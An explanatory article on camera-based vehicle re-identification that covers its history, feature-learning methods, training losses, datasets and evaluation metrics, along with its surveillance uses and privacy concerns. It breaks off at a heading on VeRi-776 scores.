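# Camera-based vehicle re-identification: how it works, how it is used for surveillance, and how privacy might be protected

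## What camera-based vehicle re-identification is

Vehicle re-identification is the task of deciding whether images from different cameras, or from different times, show the same individual vehicle. Software usually does this by comparing how the vehicles look, so it can work even when the number plate is illegible. Traffic engineers began working on the problem in the 1990s to measure journey times, and police forces now use related tools to find particular cars.

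A grey hatchback might pass three cameras as it crosses a town. The first, mounted low at a junction, captures the front plate clearly. The second covers four lanes from a tall mast on a bridge, so the plate is a blur a few pixels wide. At the third, in a retail park, a van hides the plate but not the bonnet, roof or windscreen sticker. A system that only reads plates would get one usable record of the car. Re-identification software could get three, because it compares the cars seen at the bridge and the retail park with the one at the junction and links the records if the cars look similar enough. The plate number from the junction then labels the other two records as well.

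For *Learning Feature Aggregation in Temporal Domain for Re-Identification*, Brno researchers Špaňhel, Sochor and colleagues (2019) filmed 17,681 vehicles with 66 cameras. A zoomed-in camera recorded the plates, but most images from the other cameras were too small for anyone to read them. The researchers used the plates only to establish which images showed the same vehicle, and the software had to match the vehicles by appearance.

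A few terms recur from here on. A sighting is one record of one vehicle at one camera at one time. The image that someone wants to find again is the query, and the stored images that the software compares with it make up the gallery. Comparing the pictures themselves is slow, so a model first turns each picture into a feature vector, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in one of the Brno set-ups, before compression) computed so that images of the same vehicle lie close together. Zakria, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in Vehicle Re-identification Past, Present, and Future*, write the task as a formula:

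T = arg min D(Tᵢ, Q), over all Tᵢ in the gallery

Here Q is the feature vector of the query, each Tᵢ is the feature vector of one gallery image, and D is the distance between them. The answer T is the gallery image nearest the query. In practice, the software returns a ranked list with T at the top.

However, the formula always picks the nearest match, even if the wanted car never passed any of the cameras. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by making sure that the gallery contains the right vehicle, as Špaňhel and colleagues did. A detective searching a city's cameras cannot be sure that the wanted car was recorded at all.

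### Four neighbouring tasks

Detection means finding whether a picture contains a vehicle, and where. The output is normally a rectangle around the vehicle. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Scale Vehicle Re-Identification in Urban Surveillance Videos*, had people draw these rectangles on street footage before any matching began, and discarded those smaller than 64 by 64 pixels.

Classification puts the vehicle in a category, such as a make and model. Thousands of cars share each category, so a correct answer only narrows down which car it could be. Liu and colleagues wrote that they could not use the existing collections of car pictures, which were made for classification, because nothing in the surveillance pictures in them linked a car at one camera to the same car at another.

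Tracking a car within one camera's view is fairly easy because the car moves only a little between video frames, so its position is usually enough to tell which car it is. This stops working once the car leaves the view. *CityFlow* (Tang, Naphade and colleagues, 2019) treats single-camera tracking and re-identification as separate research problems, and describes tracking across a whole camera network as combining the two with information about time and place.

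Vehicle re-identification is most often confused with plate reading. An automated licence plate reader (ALPR) converts part of an image into a string of characters, which can be checked for an exact match and linked to an owner through a vehicle register. Comparing appearance shows only how similar two vehicles look, which does not by itself identify anyone, but it can work with poorer images. *Vision-based Vehicle Re-identification in Bridge Scenario using Flock Similarity* (2024) argues that matching whole vehicles tolerates lower resolution because a vehicle covers far more of the image than its plate does, and that an object blocking the plate rarely hides the rest of the car.

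Researchers disagree on whether re-identification should use the plate. Liu and colleagues concluded that appearance is good for quickly finding similar vehicles, but that an exact match needs the plate. In a later set of slides, Liu (2020) describes a search that filters the gallery by appearance, refines the result with plates, and then re-ranks it by time and place. Tang and colleagues argued instead that researchers should leave plates out to protect drivers, and they blacked out plates and faces in their own video.

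The bridge paper also lists better privacy protection among the advantages of appearance matching. The claim has some merit. Alvar, Uyanik and Bajić (2022), in *License Plate Privacy in Collaborative Visual Analysis of Traffic Scenes*, warn that a system that recognises plates can build up patterns of the owners' behaviour, and no register links a feature vector to an owner. But the protection ends once any camera on the route captures a legible plate. One clear picture of the grey hatchback's plate was enough to link its number to all three sightings.

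### Why the task is hard

Cars are mass-produced, and two of the same model and colour may differ only by a scratch. *Generalization Limits in Vehicle Re-Identification* (Ben Mabrouk, Tadros and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two widely used research datasets, at least 90% of the vehicles in each test set had several others of the same type, colour and model among the training images.

The same car can also look very different from different angles. A front view shows the headlights, grille and windscreen, while a rear view shows the tail lights and boot lid, so the two pictures have almost no surface in common. Two different cars seen from the same angle can look more alike than one car seen from two angles. Pedestrians are easier in this respect, as Zakria and colleagues note, because the colour and texture of their clothes stay much the same from any side.

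Ben Mabrouk and colleagues therefore treat the task as two problems. When both images show the same side, the software can compare details such as stickers, scratches and logos. When one shows the front and the other the rear, it has to rely on colour, general shape and what it has learned about how fronts and rears go together. The researchers call matching across views "inherently ambiguous". For example, a picture from the front may not show whether the vehicle is carrying a load at the back.

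The ambiguity depends a good deal on the size of the gallery. In *Front-to-Back*, Mots'oehli and Babeli (2026) showed people the front of a vehicle and asked them to pick out its rear from a small group of candidates. People were right more than nine times in ten, and the best model about three times in four. Colour and body shape rule out most candidates in such a small group, but they would narrow the choice far less in a gallery holding a day of city traffic, which would include many grey hatchbacks.

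Changes in light make re-identification harder. Liu and colleagues found that shadows and reflections from the bodywork could change a car's recorded colour dramatically between cameras. A car further from the lens also takes up fewer pixels. Colour is even less dependable after dark. Malik and Russell (1997), who matched cars between freeway cameras in California, reported in *Traffic Surveillance And Detection Technology Development* that the value of colour and speed as clues varied enormously with conditions, and gave night-time as an example. Some of the standard research data includes little variation in light. Liu and colleagues, for example, took all their images in a single hour, between four and five in the afternoon.

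### The cameras

Operators monitor traffic with cameras mounted on poles at junctions and along main roads. Tang and colleagues used 40 of these cameras at 10 intersections in a mid-sized US city, with up to 2.5 km between cameras filming at the same time. Some views overlapped, and some cameras had fisheye lenses, which distort a car's shape in the image. Ordinary street-surveillance cameras provide similar footage. Liu and colleagues used 20 of them, which covered about one square kilometre and pointed in whatever direction their installers had chosen.

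Roadside plate readers, by contrast, are designed to take legible pictures of plates. According to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, police mount them on fixed poles and patrol cars and also carry handheld versions, and each scan logs the time, the date, the vehicle's coordinates and pictures of the car. Equipment that a town buys to read plates therefore also collects the pictures needed for appearance matching. Jalopnik's *Flock's 80,000 AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras Can Find Your Car* puts the network of one US company, Flock Safety, at 80,000 cameras in 49 states, and they record body type, stickers and roof racks along with the plate.

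Private operators also run cameras, for instance at the gates of car parks and housing estates. Some cameras are mounted on vehicles. Mots'oehli and Babeli recorded traffic on South African roads with one camera on a car's windscreen and another on its rear window, each costing under 100 dollars. Cameras on drones are more recent. *VisDrone-ReID* (2026) discusses a dataset that pairs drone images of vehicles with images from the ground, and notes how much the change of viewpoint hurts matching.

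### From road loops to learned features

Early work on the problem was done for traffic engineering and had little to do with policing. Engineers wanted to know how long it took to drive a stretch of road. A sensor at one point cannot measure that, so they needed to recognise the same car at both ends.

Many roads already had a suitable sensor under the surface, the inductive loop, which is a coil of wire whose electrical properties change when a mass of metal passes over it. Ritchie and Sun (1998), in *Section Related Measures of Traffic System Performance*, sampled that change every few milliseconds to get a waveform for each vehicle. They reduced the waveform to what they already called a feature vector and looked for its match at the next loop station, on a freeway in Lafayette, California. Khan and Ullah (2019), in *A survey of advances in vision-based vehicle re-identification*, say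 one strength of loops is that the signatures "cannot be traced to individual vehicles". That seems too strong. No register lists the signatures, but the method is meant to follow an individual vehicle from one station to the next, and Ritchie and Sun described its output for one car as origin and destination tracking.

Camera-based systems appeared in the same decade. *2D Matching of 3D Moving Objects in Color Outdoor Scenes*, from 1994, describes a system that cut vehicles out of street scenes and compared their colour histograms, which count how much of each colour an image contains, to rule out unlikely pairs. The system then compared the edges of the remaining vehicles. The aim was again to calculate an average travel time.

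Malik and Russell's system was more ambitious. A computer at each freeway camera sent a central site a report on every vehicle, with its time, lane, speed, size and colour. For any pair of reports from neighbouring cameras, the central computer worked out how probable the downstream features were if both reports came from one car:

P(downstream features | upstream features) = P(lane) × P(size) × P(colour) × P(arrival time)

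The system kept updating these factors from its earlier matches. In one sample, 13 of the matched cars had started in lane 4 and 7 of those had moved to lane 2 by the next camera, so the estimated probability of that move was 0.54. Arrival time was especially useful because it immediately ruled out most pairs. Malik and Russell pointed out that the product of these factors is not the probability that the match is correct. That probability also depends on all the other cars on the road, since a close resemblance is weak evidence if five other vehicles resemble the query equally well.

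Huang and Russell (1997), in *Object Identification in a Bayesian Context*, stated the general problem of deciding whether two observed objects are the same object. *Person Re-identification* (2016), a survey of the related field that matches people instead of vehicles, places their work near the beginning of that field's history.

For years afterwards, engineers still chose the features by hand. Sumalee, Wang and colleagues described each vehicle by its colour, type and length in *Probabilistic fusion of vehicle features for reidentification and travel time estimation*. Researchers later trained neural networks to learn the features from examples, which required many pictures of the same cars at different cameras.

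In 2016, Liu and colleagues released VeRi, an early dataset with over 40,000 images of 619 vehicles. Six people working full-time took more than a month to match the vehicles across cameras, even though they could use number plates where these were readable. On VeRi, hand-designed texture features ranked the right car first for about 3% of queries and colour features for about 47%, while a network trained to recognise car models did so for 59%. Larger datasets soon followed. Khan and Ullah list VehicleID, also from 2016, with 26,267 cars seen from the front or the rear. According to Liu's slides, VERI-Wild covered 40,671 vehicles and 174 cameras by 2019.

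### What it is for

Measuring travel time is still the simplest use. Zakria and colleagues list eighteen others, including average-speed checks, congestion estimates, toll collection and gate control. Malik and Russell intended their results to help control traffic signals and roadside message boards. This kind of work can tolerate many missed cars. Malik and Russell averaged the travel times of the vehicles they matched and scaled up the counts to account for the rest, assuming the matched vehicles were typical. Measuring travel time doesn't require knowing whose car it was, and an operator could delete the individual matches after calculating the average.

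A thief can change the plates on a stolen car in minutes, but its colour, body and dents stay the same. Police in Providence, Rhode Island, had to find a particular car after the shooting at Brown University in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a witness had connected the suspect with a Nissan sedan with Florida plates, which led officers to use a network of more than 70 Flock cameras. It also reported that the suspect later stuck a Maine plate over the car's own. Investigators found 14 sightings of the car and got its full plate number from the footage, according to Ocean State Media's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting*. CBS News reported that the number led to a rental company, whose rental agreement had the suspect's real name. The search relied on a description, pictures and plate reading, so it is poor evidence for appearance matching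 alone, but it shows how a car's description can lead to a person's name.

It also shows the privacy problem. A second Fortune (2025) article, citing a police affidavit, reported that the sightings began nearly two weeks before the shooting. The police had no crime to connect with that car then, and the cameras were recording other passing cars in the same way. A car's movements are usually its driver's movements, and appearance matching can extend the record to places where no camera could read the plate.

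## How a model turns a vehicle image into comparable numbers

Software first detects each vehicle in a video frame and cuts out the rectangle around it. For the VERI-Wild dataset, this was done with a detector called YOLO-v2, according to V7 Labs' catalogue page *A Large-Scale Dataset for Vehicle Re-Identification in the Wild*. Most research begins after this step, and *PVSS*, a paper on a complete vehicle search system, notes that existing methods usually assume well-cropped images. Real detectors sometimes draw the rectangle so loosely that it includes part of the next car, or so tightly that it cuts off a detail needed for a match, such as a roof rack.

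The software then resizes the crop, because a network normally requires every image to have the same dimensions. *DiffReID* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 256 × 256 pixels for vehicles. Enlarging a small crop adds no detail, so a car that was 64 pixels wide in the video is no clearer at 256. Stretching every crop into a square also distorts the vehicle's proportions, which makes a long estate car look more like a short hatchback.

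The last step is to turn this square of pixels into a list of numbers. For a long time, engineers wrote the rules for this themselves.

### Colour and texture

To build a colour histogram, software divides the range of possible colours into bins, counts the pixels that fall into each bin and divides by the total. With only three bins (light, dark and strongly coloured), a white saloon might come out as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, since most of the picture is paint and the rest is glass, tyres and lights. The same car at another camera might give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One common comparison, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, multiplies the matching bins, takes the square roots and adds them up:

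√(0.6 × 0.5) + √(0.3 × 0.3) + √(0.1 × 0.2) = 0.99

Identical histograms score 1. A red hatchback with bins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 would score 0.75 against the first picture of the saloon. Mots'oehli and Babeli used a distance based on this coefficient to compare histograms of hue, saturation and brightness.

A plain histogram ignores where the colours are, so a white car with a red door and a white car with a red roof can get the same numbers. To keep some of the layout, Liu and colleagues shrank each picture to 64 × 128 pixels, described the colour of every 4 × 4 patch, and matched each patch to the nearest of 350 standard patterns. They cut the picture into 16 strips and counted the patterns in each strip separately, which gave 16 × 350 = 5,600 numbers per picture.

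Texture descriptors record edges. Liu and colleagues used SIFT, which describes a small patch of an image by the directions and strengths of the edges in it. They sorted these patches into 10,000 standard patterns and again counted how often each occurred. Such counts can separate a grey van from a grey hatchback because their grilles, lights and panel gaps differ. But texture did far worse than colour in their tests. They explain that cars of the same model have similar textures and that a car's texture changes with the camera angle.

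Neither method can therefore distinguish two white saloons of the same model, because they have the same proportions of white paint and dark glass and the same edges around the same headlights. Driving into shade can also make either car's colour histogram differ from its earlier one. In the dataset that Liu and colleagues collected, 41% of the vehicles were saloons and 22% were white, which would make about 56 white saloons among 619 vehicles if colour and body type were independent. When the researchers combined texture, colour and the output of a neural network into one score, they gave the network a weight of 0.7 and the other two a combined 0.3.

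### A network that outputs a vector

A convolutional neural network passes the image through a series of filters. Each filter is a small grid of numbers, called weights. The software slides the filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds the results. Filters in the first layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour. Later filters work on the output of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger arrangements, such as a headlight beside a grille.

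ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers, is a standard choice. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification*, fed it pictures of 256 × 128 pixels and got a grid of 8 × 4 positions, with 2,048 numbers at each position. Averaging across the positions gives a single feature vector of 2,048 numbers. Nobody chooses what each number measures, and many measure something that has no simple name.

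Software usually compares two such vectors, u and v, by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the product of their lengths means that only their directions affect the similarity. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), it is 1, even though the second vector is twice as long. Straight-line distance gives the same ranking if the software first scales every vector to length 1, because the squared distance is then 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

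Shen (2017) describes earlier work in which a classifier took a pair of vehicle images and decided whether they showed the same vehicle. Such a classifier has to run again for every pair. With feature vectors, the software runs the network once on each picture as it arrives and stores the result, a short list of numbers. To search a million stored pictures, it runs the network once more, on the query picture, and compares the new list with each stored list by a quick multiplication.

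### Training with the identity loss

A network's weights start out random or come from another task, and neither kind is much use for telling individual cars apart. Mots'oehli and Babeli tested two general-purpose image models that had not been trained to match vehicles. On small groups of candidates, DINOv2 chose the right vehicle 49% of the time and SigLIP2 74%, compared with 48% for the colour histogram. They point out that these models learned to group similar content, so two white saloons may get nearly the same vector.

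Training for re-identification needs pictures with labels that give the identity of each vehicle. The simplest method treats the problem as a quiz with a fixed list of answers. Engineers add a temporary final layer that has one output for each vehicle in the training set and converts the outputs into probabilities. The identity loss measures how wrong those probabilities are:

L = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to vehicle i, and qᵢ is 1 for the correct vehicle and 0 for the others. The sum therefore reduces to −log p for the correct vehicle. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. The training software calculates how each weight affects the loss (the gradient), adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many thousands of pictures.

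During training, the network learns to identify which vehicle from a fixed list appears in an image, but the vehicles in a real search were not on that list. After training, engineers therefore discard the final layer and keep the vector that fed into it. They hope that the features that separated the training vehicles will also separate new ones. A network can do very well in training by memorising the vehicles on the list, and Luo and colleagues describe a partial remedy called label smoothing. It lowers the target for the correct vehicle from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the remainder over the others, which discourages extreme confidence.

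### Training with the triplet loss

The identity loss never compares two pictures directly. The triplet loss does, using three pictures at a time: an anchor a, a positive p that shows the same vehicle, and a negative n that shows a different one. If d is the distance between two feature vectors, the loss is

L = max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + m)

The margin m sets how much closer the positive has to be than the negative. Luo and colleagues set it to 0.3. Suppose that the anchor is 0.6 from the positive and 0.8 from the negative. The order is already right, but the gap of 0.2 is smaller than the margin:

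L = max(0, 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.3) = 0.1

The loss is above zero, so it has a gradient, and following that gradient downhill moves the positive's vector towards the anchor's and the negative's vector away from it. The anchor's vector also moves towards the positive's and away from the negative's. If the distances from the anchor to the positive and the negative become 0.55 and 0.85, the gap reaches 0.3, the loss falls to zero and this triplet has no further effect. Training moves the vectors by adjusting only the network's weights. Every picture goes through the same weights, so an adjustment that fixes one triplet also shifts the vectors of all the other vehicles and may make some of them worse.

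What the network learns depends on which three pictures the software groups together. If a white saloon is paired with a red lorry as its negative, the loss soon falls to zero and the network learns nothing more from them. Another white saloon of the same model is a far more useful negative. If all three pictures show the front, the network can lower the loss only by finding some small difference between the two saloons. That difference might not be visible if the positive showed the rear instead. Ben Mabrouk and colleagues note that the viewpoints in the sample affect what kind of information a network learns. They also warn that, without adequate supervision, these methods can settle on spurious similarities.

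Luo and colleagues loaded 64 pictures at a time, four each of 16 people, to get many triplets from each batch. Each picture has three possible positives and 60 possible negatives, which makes 11,520 triplets per batch. Their work concerns pedestrians, but vehicle researchers use much the same method.

The triplet loss also has a weakness, because it depends only on the difference between two distances, one to a matching image and one to a non-matching image. Luo and colleagues give the example of distances of 0.3 and 0.5, which produce a loss of 0.1, as do distances of 1.3 and 1.5. Pictures of one vehicle can therefore stay widely scattered as long as other vehicles are even further away. To address this, Luo and colleagues added a third loss, the centre loss, which penalises each vector's distance from the average position of its own identity. It improved their results only slightly.

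Most systems use the identity and triplet losses together, and the two can conflict. The identity loss mainly separates vectors by angle, while the triplet loss usually works on straight-line distance, so a training step that lowers one loss can raise the other. Luo and colleagues added a normalising layer, which rescales the numbers in the vector. They applied the triplet loss before this layer and the identity loss after it. *Stronger Baseline for Person Re-Identification* (2021) disputes their explanation and argues that this layer is not the critical factor. Its method scales the vectors to length 1 before computing the triplet loss, so that both losses work on angles.

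### Parts and viewpoints

Averaging over the whole image mixes the headlights, doors and roof into one vector. When two cameras capture different sides of a car, much of each image's vector describes surfaces the other camera did not capture. Part-based methods are designed to represent these surfaces separately.

*Orientation Invariant Feature Embedding and Spatial Temporal Regularization* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained to find landmarks on a vehicle. According to Khan and Ullah, it locates 20 key points and groups them into four regions by the direction they face. The system computes one vector for the whole vehicle and one for each region, then merges all five. A later method called SPAN divides the vehicle into front, side and rear, compares each separately, and gives more weight to whichever takes up more of the picture.

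Separating the parts does not help when the two pictures have no part in common. Khan and Ullah describe a 2018 method that handles this case by estimating, from a single picture, the features the vehicle would show from other angles. The estimate can be good for features shared by cars of the same model, such as the shape of the tail lights, but it can't reveal a dent in the rear bumper from a picture of the bonnet.

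Another approach changes the training. The triplet loss normally pushes a car's front and rear views close together, even though they look very different. Group-sensitive triplet embedding, also from 2018, sorts each vehicle's pictures into a few groups of similar ones, then forms triplets both within a vehicle's groups and between vehicles. The network can then keep the front views in one tight cluster and the rear views in another nearby, instead of putting them all in one.

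### Attention to small marks

Averaging also nearly erases the small marks that can distinguish two white saloons, such as a sticker, a dent, a roof rack or an object behind the windscreen. ResNet-50 reduces a 256 × 256 pixel image to an 8 × 8 grid of cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels, and a parking permit might occupy part of one of the 64 cells. Luo and colleagues removed the network's last reduction step, enlarging the grid to 16 × 16 with little extra computation. The permit then fills more of its cell, but that cell counts for only 1/256 of the average.

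An attention mechanism replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small extra part of the network, adjusted during training, computes each cell's weight from the cell's contents. If permits help to tell cars apart, the permit's cell might end up with a tenth of the total weight. Some researchers instead specify the marks in advance. Khan and Ullah describe a 2017 network that combined separate outputs for the car's colour, its model and the marks pasted on its windscreen. According to Ben Mabrouk and colleagues, adding information about the vehicle's pose or parts has improved results by up to 5% on one common dataset.

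The opposite failure is to rely too heavily on a single mark. A passing van may hide the sticker, or the driver may peel it off. Engineers therefore often blank out a random rectangle in some of the training pictures, so that the network has to use the rest of the vehicle too. This can help on the cameras used for training but may reduce accuracy on new ones. Luo and colleagues trained on one collection of pedestrian pictures and tested on another, and found that leaving out the blanking raised the share of correct first results from 27.5% to 41.4%. They suspect that blanking makes a network learn its training data too closely.

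### Transformers

Convolutional filters are small, so a convolutional network combines information from opposite ends of a car only after many layers. *CLIP-ReID* (Li, Sun and Li, 2022) reports that these networks are commonly criticised for concentrating on a small, irrelevant region of the picture. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of all the others, so the network can relate the left headlight to the right one from the start. One additional token gathers information about the whole picture, and its final value serves as the feature vector.

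Ben Mabrouk and colleagues describe two refinements in TransReID, the best-known transformer for this task. The model computes extra summary tokens from subgroups of patches and joins them to the main one, which keeps local detail in the final vector. It also takes the camera's number and the viewpoint as inputs, so it can adjust for a camera that gives images a slight blue tint. A new camera has no number that the network was trained on, and Ben Mabrouk and colleagues left these inputs out when they tested the model on a different dataset.

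Transformers have many weights and need a lot of training data. Re-identification datasets are fairly small, and Li and colleagues say that training transformers on them is often unstable. Engineers therefore start with a network already trained on a much larger collection of ordinary pictures.

### Pretraining on pictures and text

For years that larger collection was usually ImageNet, in which people had sorted the pictures into a fixed set of categories. CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, learned instead from pictures paired with text (400 million pairs, according to *CLIPVehicle*, 2025). It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector. Training makes a picture's vector more similar to the vector of its own text and less similar to those of other texts. A caption can mention a roof rack or a rusty door, which a category label such as "minivan" leaves out.

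Using the text encoder for re-identification is awkward because labels such as "Vehicle 0417" are only numbers and don't describe the vehicle. Li and colleagues instead learned a description during training. They used the sentence "A photo of a [X]₁[X]₂…[X]ₘ vehicle", in which each [X] is a list of numbers that takes the place of a word.

In the first of their two training stages, they froze both encoders and adjusted only the invented words, separately for each training vehicle, until the sentence matched that vehicle's pictures and no one else's. In the second stage they froze the words and the text encoder, and trained the image encoder. It had to satisfy the identity and triplet losses as well as a third loss:

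L = −log [ exp s(V, T) / Σₖ exp s(V, Tₖ) ]

V is the picture's vector, T is the text vector of the correct vehicle, the Tₖ are the text vectors of all the training vehicles, and s is the similarity between two vectors. (The published version also smooths the labels.) This is the identity loss, except that the picture has to match a description. The invented words are not readable English, and Li and colleagues call the descriptions ambiguous. The descriptions only shape the image encoder during training. A search doesn't use them, because a car outside the training set has none.

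Li and colleagues report that CLIP's image encoder was already competitive when they trained it with only the ordinary losses, without the invented words, so much of the benefit comes from CLIP's pretraining on 400 million image-text pairs.

DiffReID, from September 2026, builds on this method. Its first training stage is nearly the same: both encoders stay frozen while the software learns four invented words for each identity. The second stage trains the image encoder together with a small diffusion model. Diffusion models are best known for generating pictures, and they learn to reverse a process that gradually buries data in random noise. In DiffReID the data is the text vector f from the first stage. After t steps of added noise it becomes

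fₜ = √ᾱₜ f + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

where ε is the noise and ᾱₜ shrinks as the steps go on. When ᾱₜ is 0.64, for example, the result is 0.8 times the text vector plus 0.6 times the noise. A small network, the denoiser, receives this mixture along with features from the photograph and learns to recover the text vector. The photograph also sets the average and the spread of the noise. A further triplet loss compares the denoised vectors with those that come straight from the image encoder, so that each kind helps to correct the other.

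At search time the software has no text vector to start from, so it draws noise based on the query picture and denoises it in ten steps. It does this three times and averages the results into the final feature vector. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary image features focus too readily on conspicuous details, whereas the text vectors hold a more compact summary of identity.

The evidence for this comes almost entirely from pictures of people, including every experiment that removed a component to measure its contribution. On the one vehicle dataset tested, DiffReID beat CLIP-ReID by 0.2 points of mean average precision. Changing only the random starting point of training moved DiffReID's score on one of the pedestrian datasets by as much as 0.6 points, so its advantage on vehicles could easily be due to chance.

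### Matching by heat at night

A model can match vehicles after dark using images from thermal cameras, which record the heat that objects give off and need no light. These images have no colour, little texture and usually low resolution, so the model has to rely mostly on shape. This makes matching difficult across viewpoints, because a car's shape looks very different from the front and from the side.

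Ginige, Gunasekara and colleagues (2026), in *VC-FeS*, deal with this by comparing like with like. Their main interest is ships, though they also test road vehicles. One network separates the vehicle from the background, and another marks which pixels belong to its front, side and rear. A transformer then computes features, and four further layers convert these into four vectors, one for the vehicle as a whole and one for each of the three sides. The total distance between a query and a gallery vehicle is

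d = ½ (d_global + r_front d_front + r_side d_side + r_rear d_rear)

Each r is the share of the visible vehicle that the corresponding face takes up in the query picture. Suppose the front fills 30% of the vehicle's outline and the side 70%, and the distances are 0.5 overall, 0.4 for the front and 0.2 for the side. The total is ½ (0.5 + 0.12 + 0.14) = 0.38. The rear has a share of zero, so the distance the network computes for it doesn't affect the total. However, the shares come only from the query, so they don't correct for a gallery picture that shows the other end of the car.

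The reported 19.7% improvement over the previous best result on thermal pictures of vehicles is relative. Mean average precision rose by 10.6 points, from 53.65 with SPAN to 64.26, on a test with only 50 vehicles. An ordinary transformer that didn't compare the sides separately had already reached 60.81, so about two thirds of the gain came from using a newer network. On colour pictures from one of the standard datasets, SPAN did slightly better than the new method.

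VC-FeS matches thermal pictures with thermal pictures. A police search might well start from a daytime colour photograph, and matching that with thermal pictures would require a model that computes comparable vectors from both. Ginige and colleagues mention earlier attempts at this, and suggest that those models may have relied less on shape than on colour.

### Where the training labels come from

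Both losses depend on knowing which training pictures show the same car. Number plates are the most convenient way to tell, and the cameras that take the pictures often capture the plates too. Khan and Ullah report that the identities in the VehicleID dataset are based on the cars' plates. *A Deep Learning-Based Approach to Progressive Vehicle Re-Identification for Urban Surveillance* (Liu, 2016) introduced an enlarged version of the VeRi dataset that includes plate labels, times and places.

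When plates are unreadable, people have to match the vehicles themselves. Liu and colleagues first had three workers sort every vehicle into one of ten colours and one of nine body types, settling disagreements by majority vote. Staff then only had to compare vehicles that were broadly alike, and they also used the time of each sighting and the positions of the cameras. V7 Labs reports that 11 volunteers spent a month cleaning 12 million raw pictures for VERI-Wild. The finished dataset has 416,314 pictures, about 3% of the raw total.

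If someone misreads a plate when labelling images and gives two white saloons the same identity, the triplet loss will push the network to ignore whatever distinguishes them. Labelling by plate also probably skews the training data towards clean cars in good light, since those are the easiest to label, while appearance matching is most needed in searches for dirty or poorly lit cars.

Training images can be labeled without reading license plates. Khan and Ullah describe a network that learned from each car's make and model, which are much cheaper to label than its identity, but these labels don't directly train it to distinguish two cars of the same model. Another dataset contains 30,000 pictures of metal toy cars on a turntable, taken from 50 directions and at three camera heights. The identity of the toy in each picture was known without tracking any real driver, but toy cars lack details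 such as parking permits and mud on the doors that can help distinguish real cars.

The feature vector can also encode information from the number plate. A crop of the whole vehicle normally includes the plate, and neither the identity loss nor the triplet loss prevents a network from using it to tell vehicles apart. Ginige and colleagues list the number plate among the features that vehicle re-identification methods use, along with shape, stickers and colour. A system sold as matching by appearance may therefore rely partly on the plate, even if it never converts the characters into text. The plates in VERI-Wild's images were masked for privacy, so a network trained on them has to learn to use other features.

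## How accurately vehicles can be told apart by appearance

Researchers test a trained model on vehicles it has never seen. Because they know which vehicle each picture shows, they can check how high the model ranks the correct matches for each query. They mostly report two scores, Rank-1 accuracy and mean average precision (mAP), and a model can score very high on the first and much lower on the second.

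### Scoring a ranking by hand

Suppose that the query shows the grey hatchback and that the gallery holds five pictures, three of which show the same car. The model ranks them like this:

| Rank | Same car? | Right pictures so far | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | no | 1 | |
| 3 | yes | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | no | 2 | |
| 5 | yes | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries in a test for which the first picture is right. This query counts as a success because the picture in the top row is right. Some papers also report Rank-5 accuracy, the share of queries with at least one right picture among the first five.

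Average precision takes in every right picture. At each one, the researcher divides the number of right pictures so far by the number of pictures so far, which gives the precision in the last column. The average precision is the mean of those values:

AP = (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.76

For a query with M right pictures in the gallery, the general formula is

AP = (1/M) Σₖ P(k) × rel(k)

where P(k) is the precision at rank k, and rel(k) is 1 if the picture at that rank is right and 0 if it is wrong. The mAP is the mean over all queries. If a second query gave the order wrong, right, right, right, wrong, its average precision would be (0.50 + 0.67 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.64. Over the two queries, Rank-1 accuracy would be 50% and mAP 70%.

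### The standard datasets

Most published scores come from four collections of pictures.

| Dataset | Cameras | Vehicles | Area | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeRi-776 | 20 | 776 | 1 km² | one hour of one afternoon |
| VehicleID | 12 | 26,267 | – | – |
| VERI-Wild | 174 | 40,671 | over 200 km² | 30 days, day and night |
| CityFlow | 40 | 666 | 10 junctions, up to 2.5 km apart | 3.25 hours of video |

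VeRi-776 is the enlarged version of VeRi that Liu introduced in 2016. Its test set has 1,678 queries and a gallery of 11,579 pictures, but these show only 200 vehicles. Liu, Tian and colleagues introduced VehicleID in *Deep Relative Distance Learning*. It has far more vehicles but shows them only from the front or the rear. Papers differ slightly on how many cameras were used for each of these two datasets.

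*VERI-Wild* (Lou, Bai and colleagues, 2019) criticised both for leaving out most of what makes the task hard in practice, such as changing light and vehicles that block one another from view. Its cameras ran around the clock for a month, in rain and fog as well as sunshine, and one vehicle appeared on 46 of them. The paper calls the viewpoints unconstrained, but *Multi-query Vehicle Re-identification* (2023) finds that most of the pictures show the front or the rear.

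CityFlow covers a wider range of angles. Each vehicle in its re-identification subset appears in about 4.5 camera views on average. Tang and colleagues set aside 333 of CityFlow's vehicles for testing.

A newer dataset, LCRI-1K, comes closer to a real city network in its number of cameras. Zheng, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Enhanced-View Experts*, gathered its pictures from 23,637 cameras over a year and masked the number plates. But the dataset follows only 1,090 vehicles, and its test uses 289. A real search would also have to rule out the other vehicles that passed those cameras, which the gallery doesn't include.

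### Scores on VeRi-776

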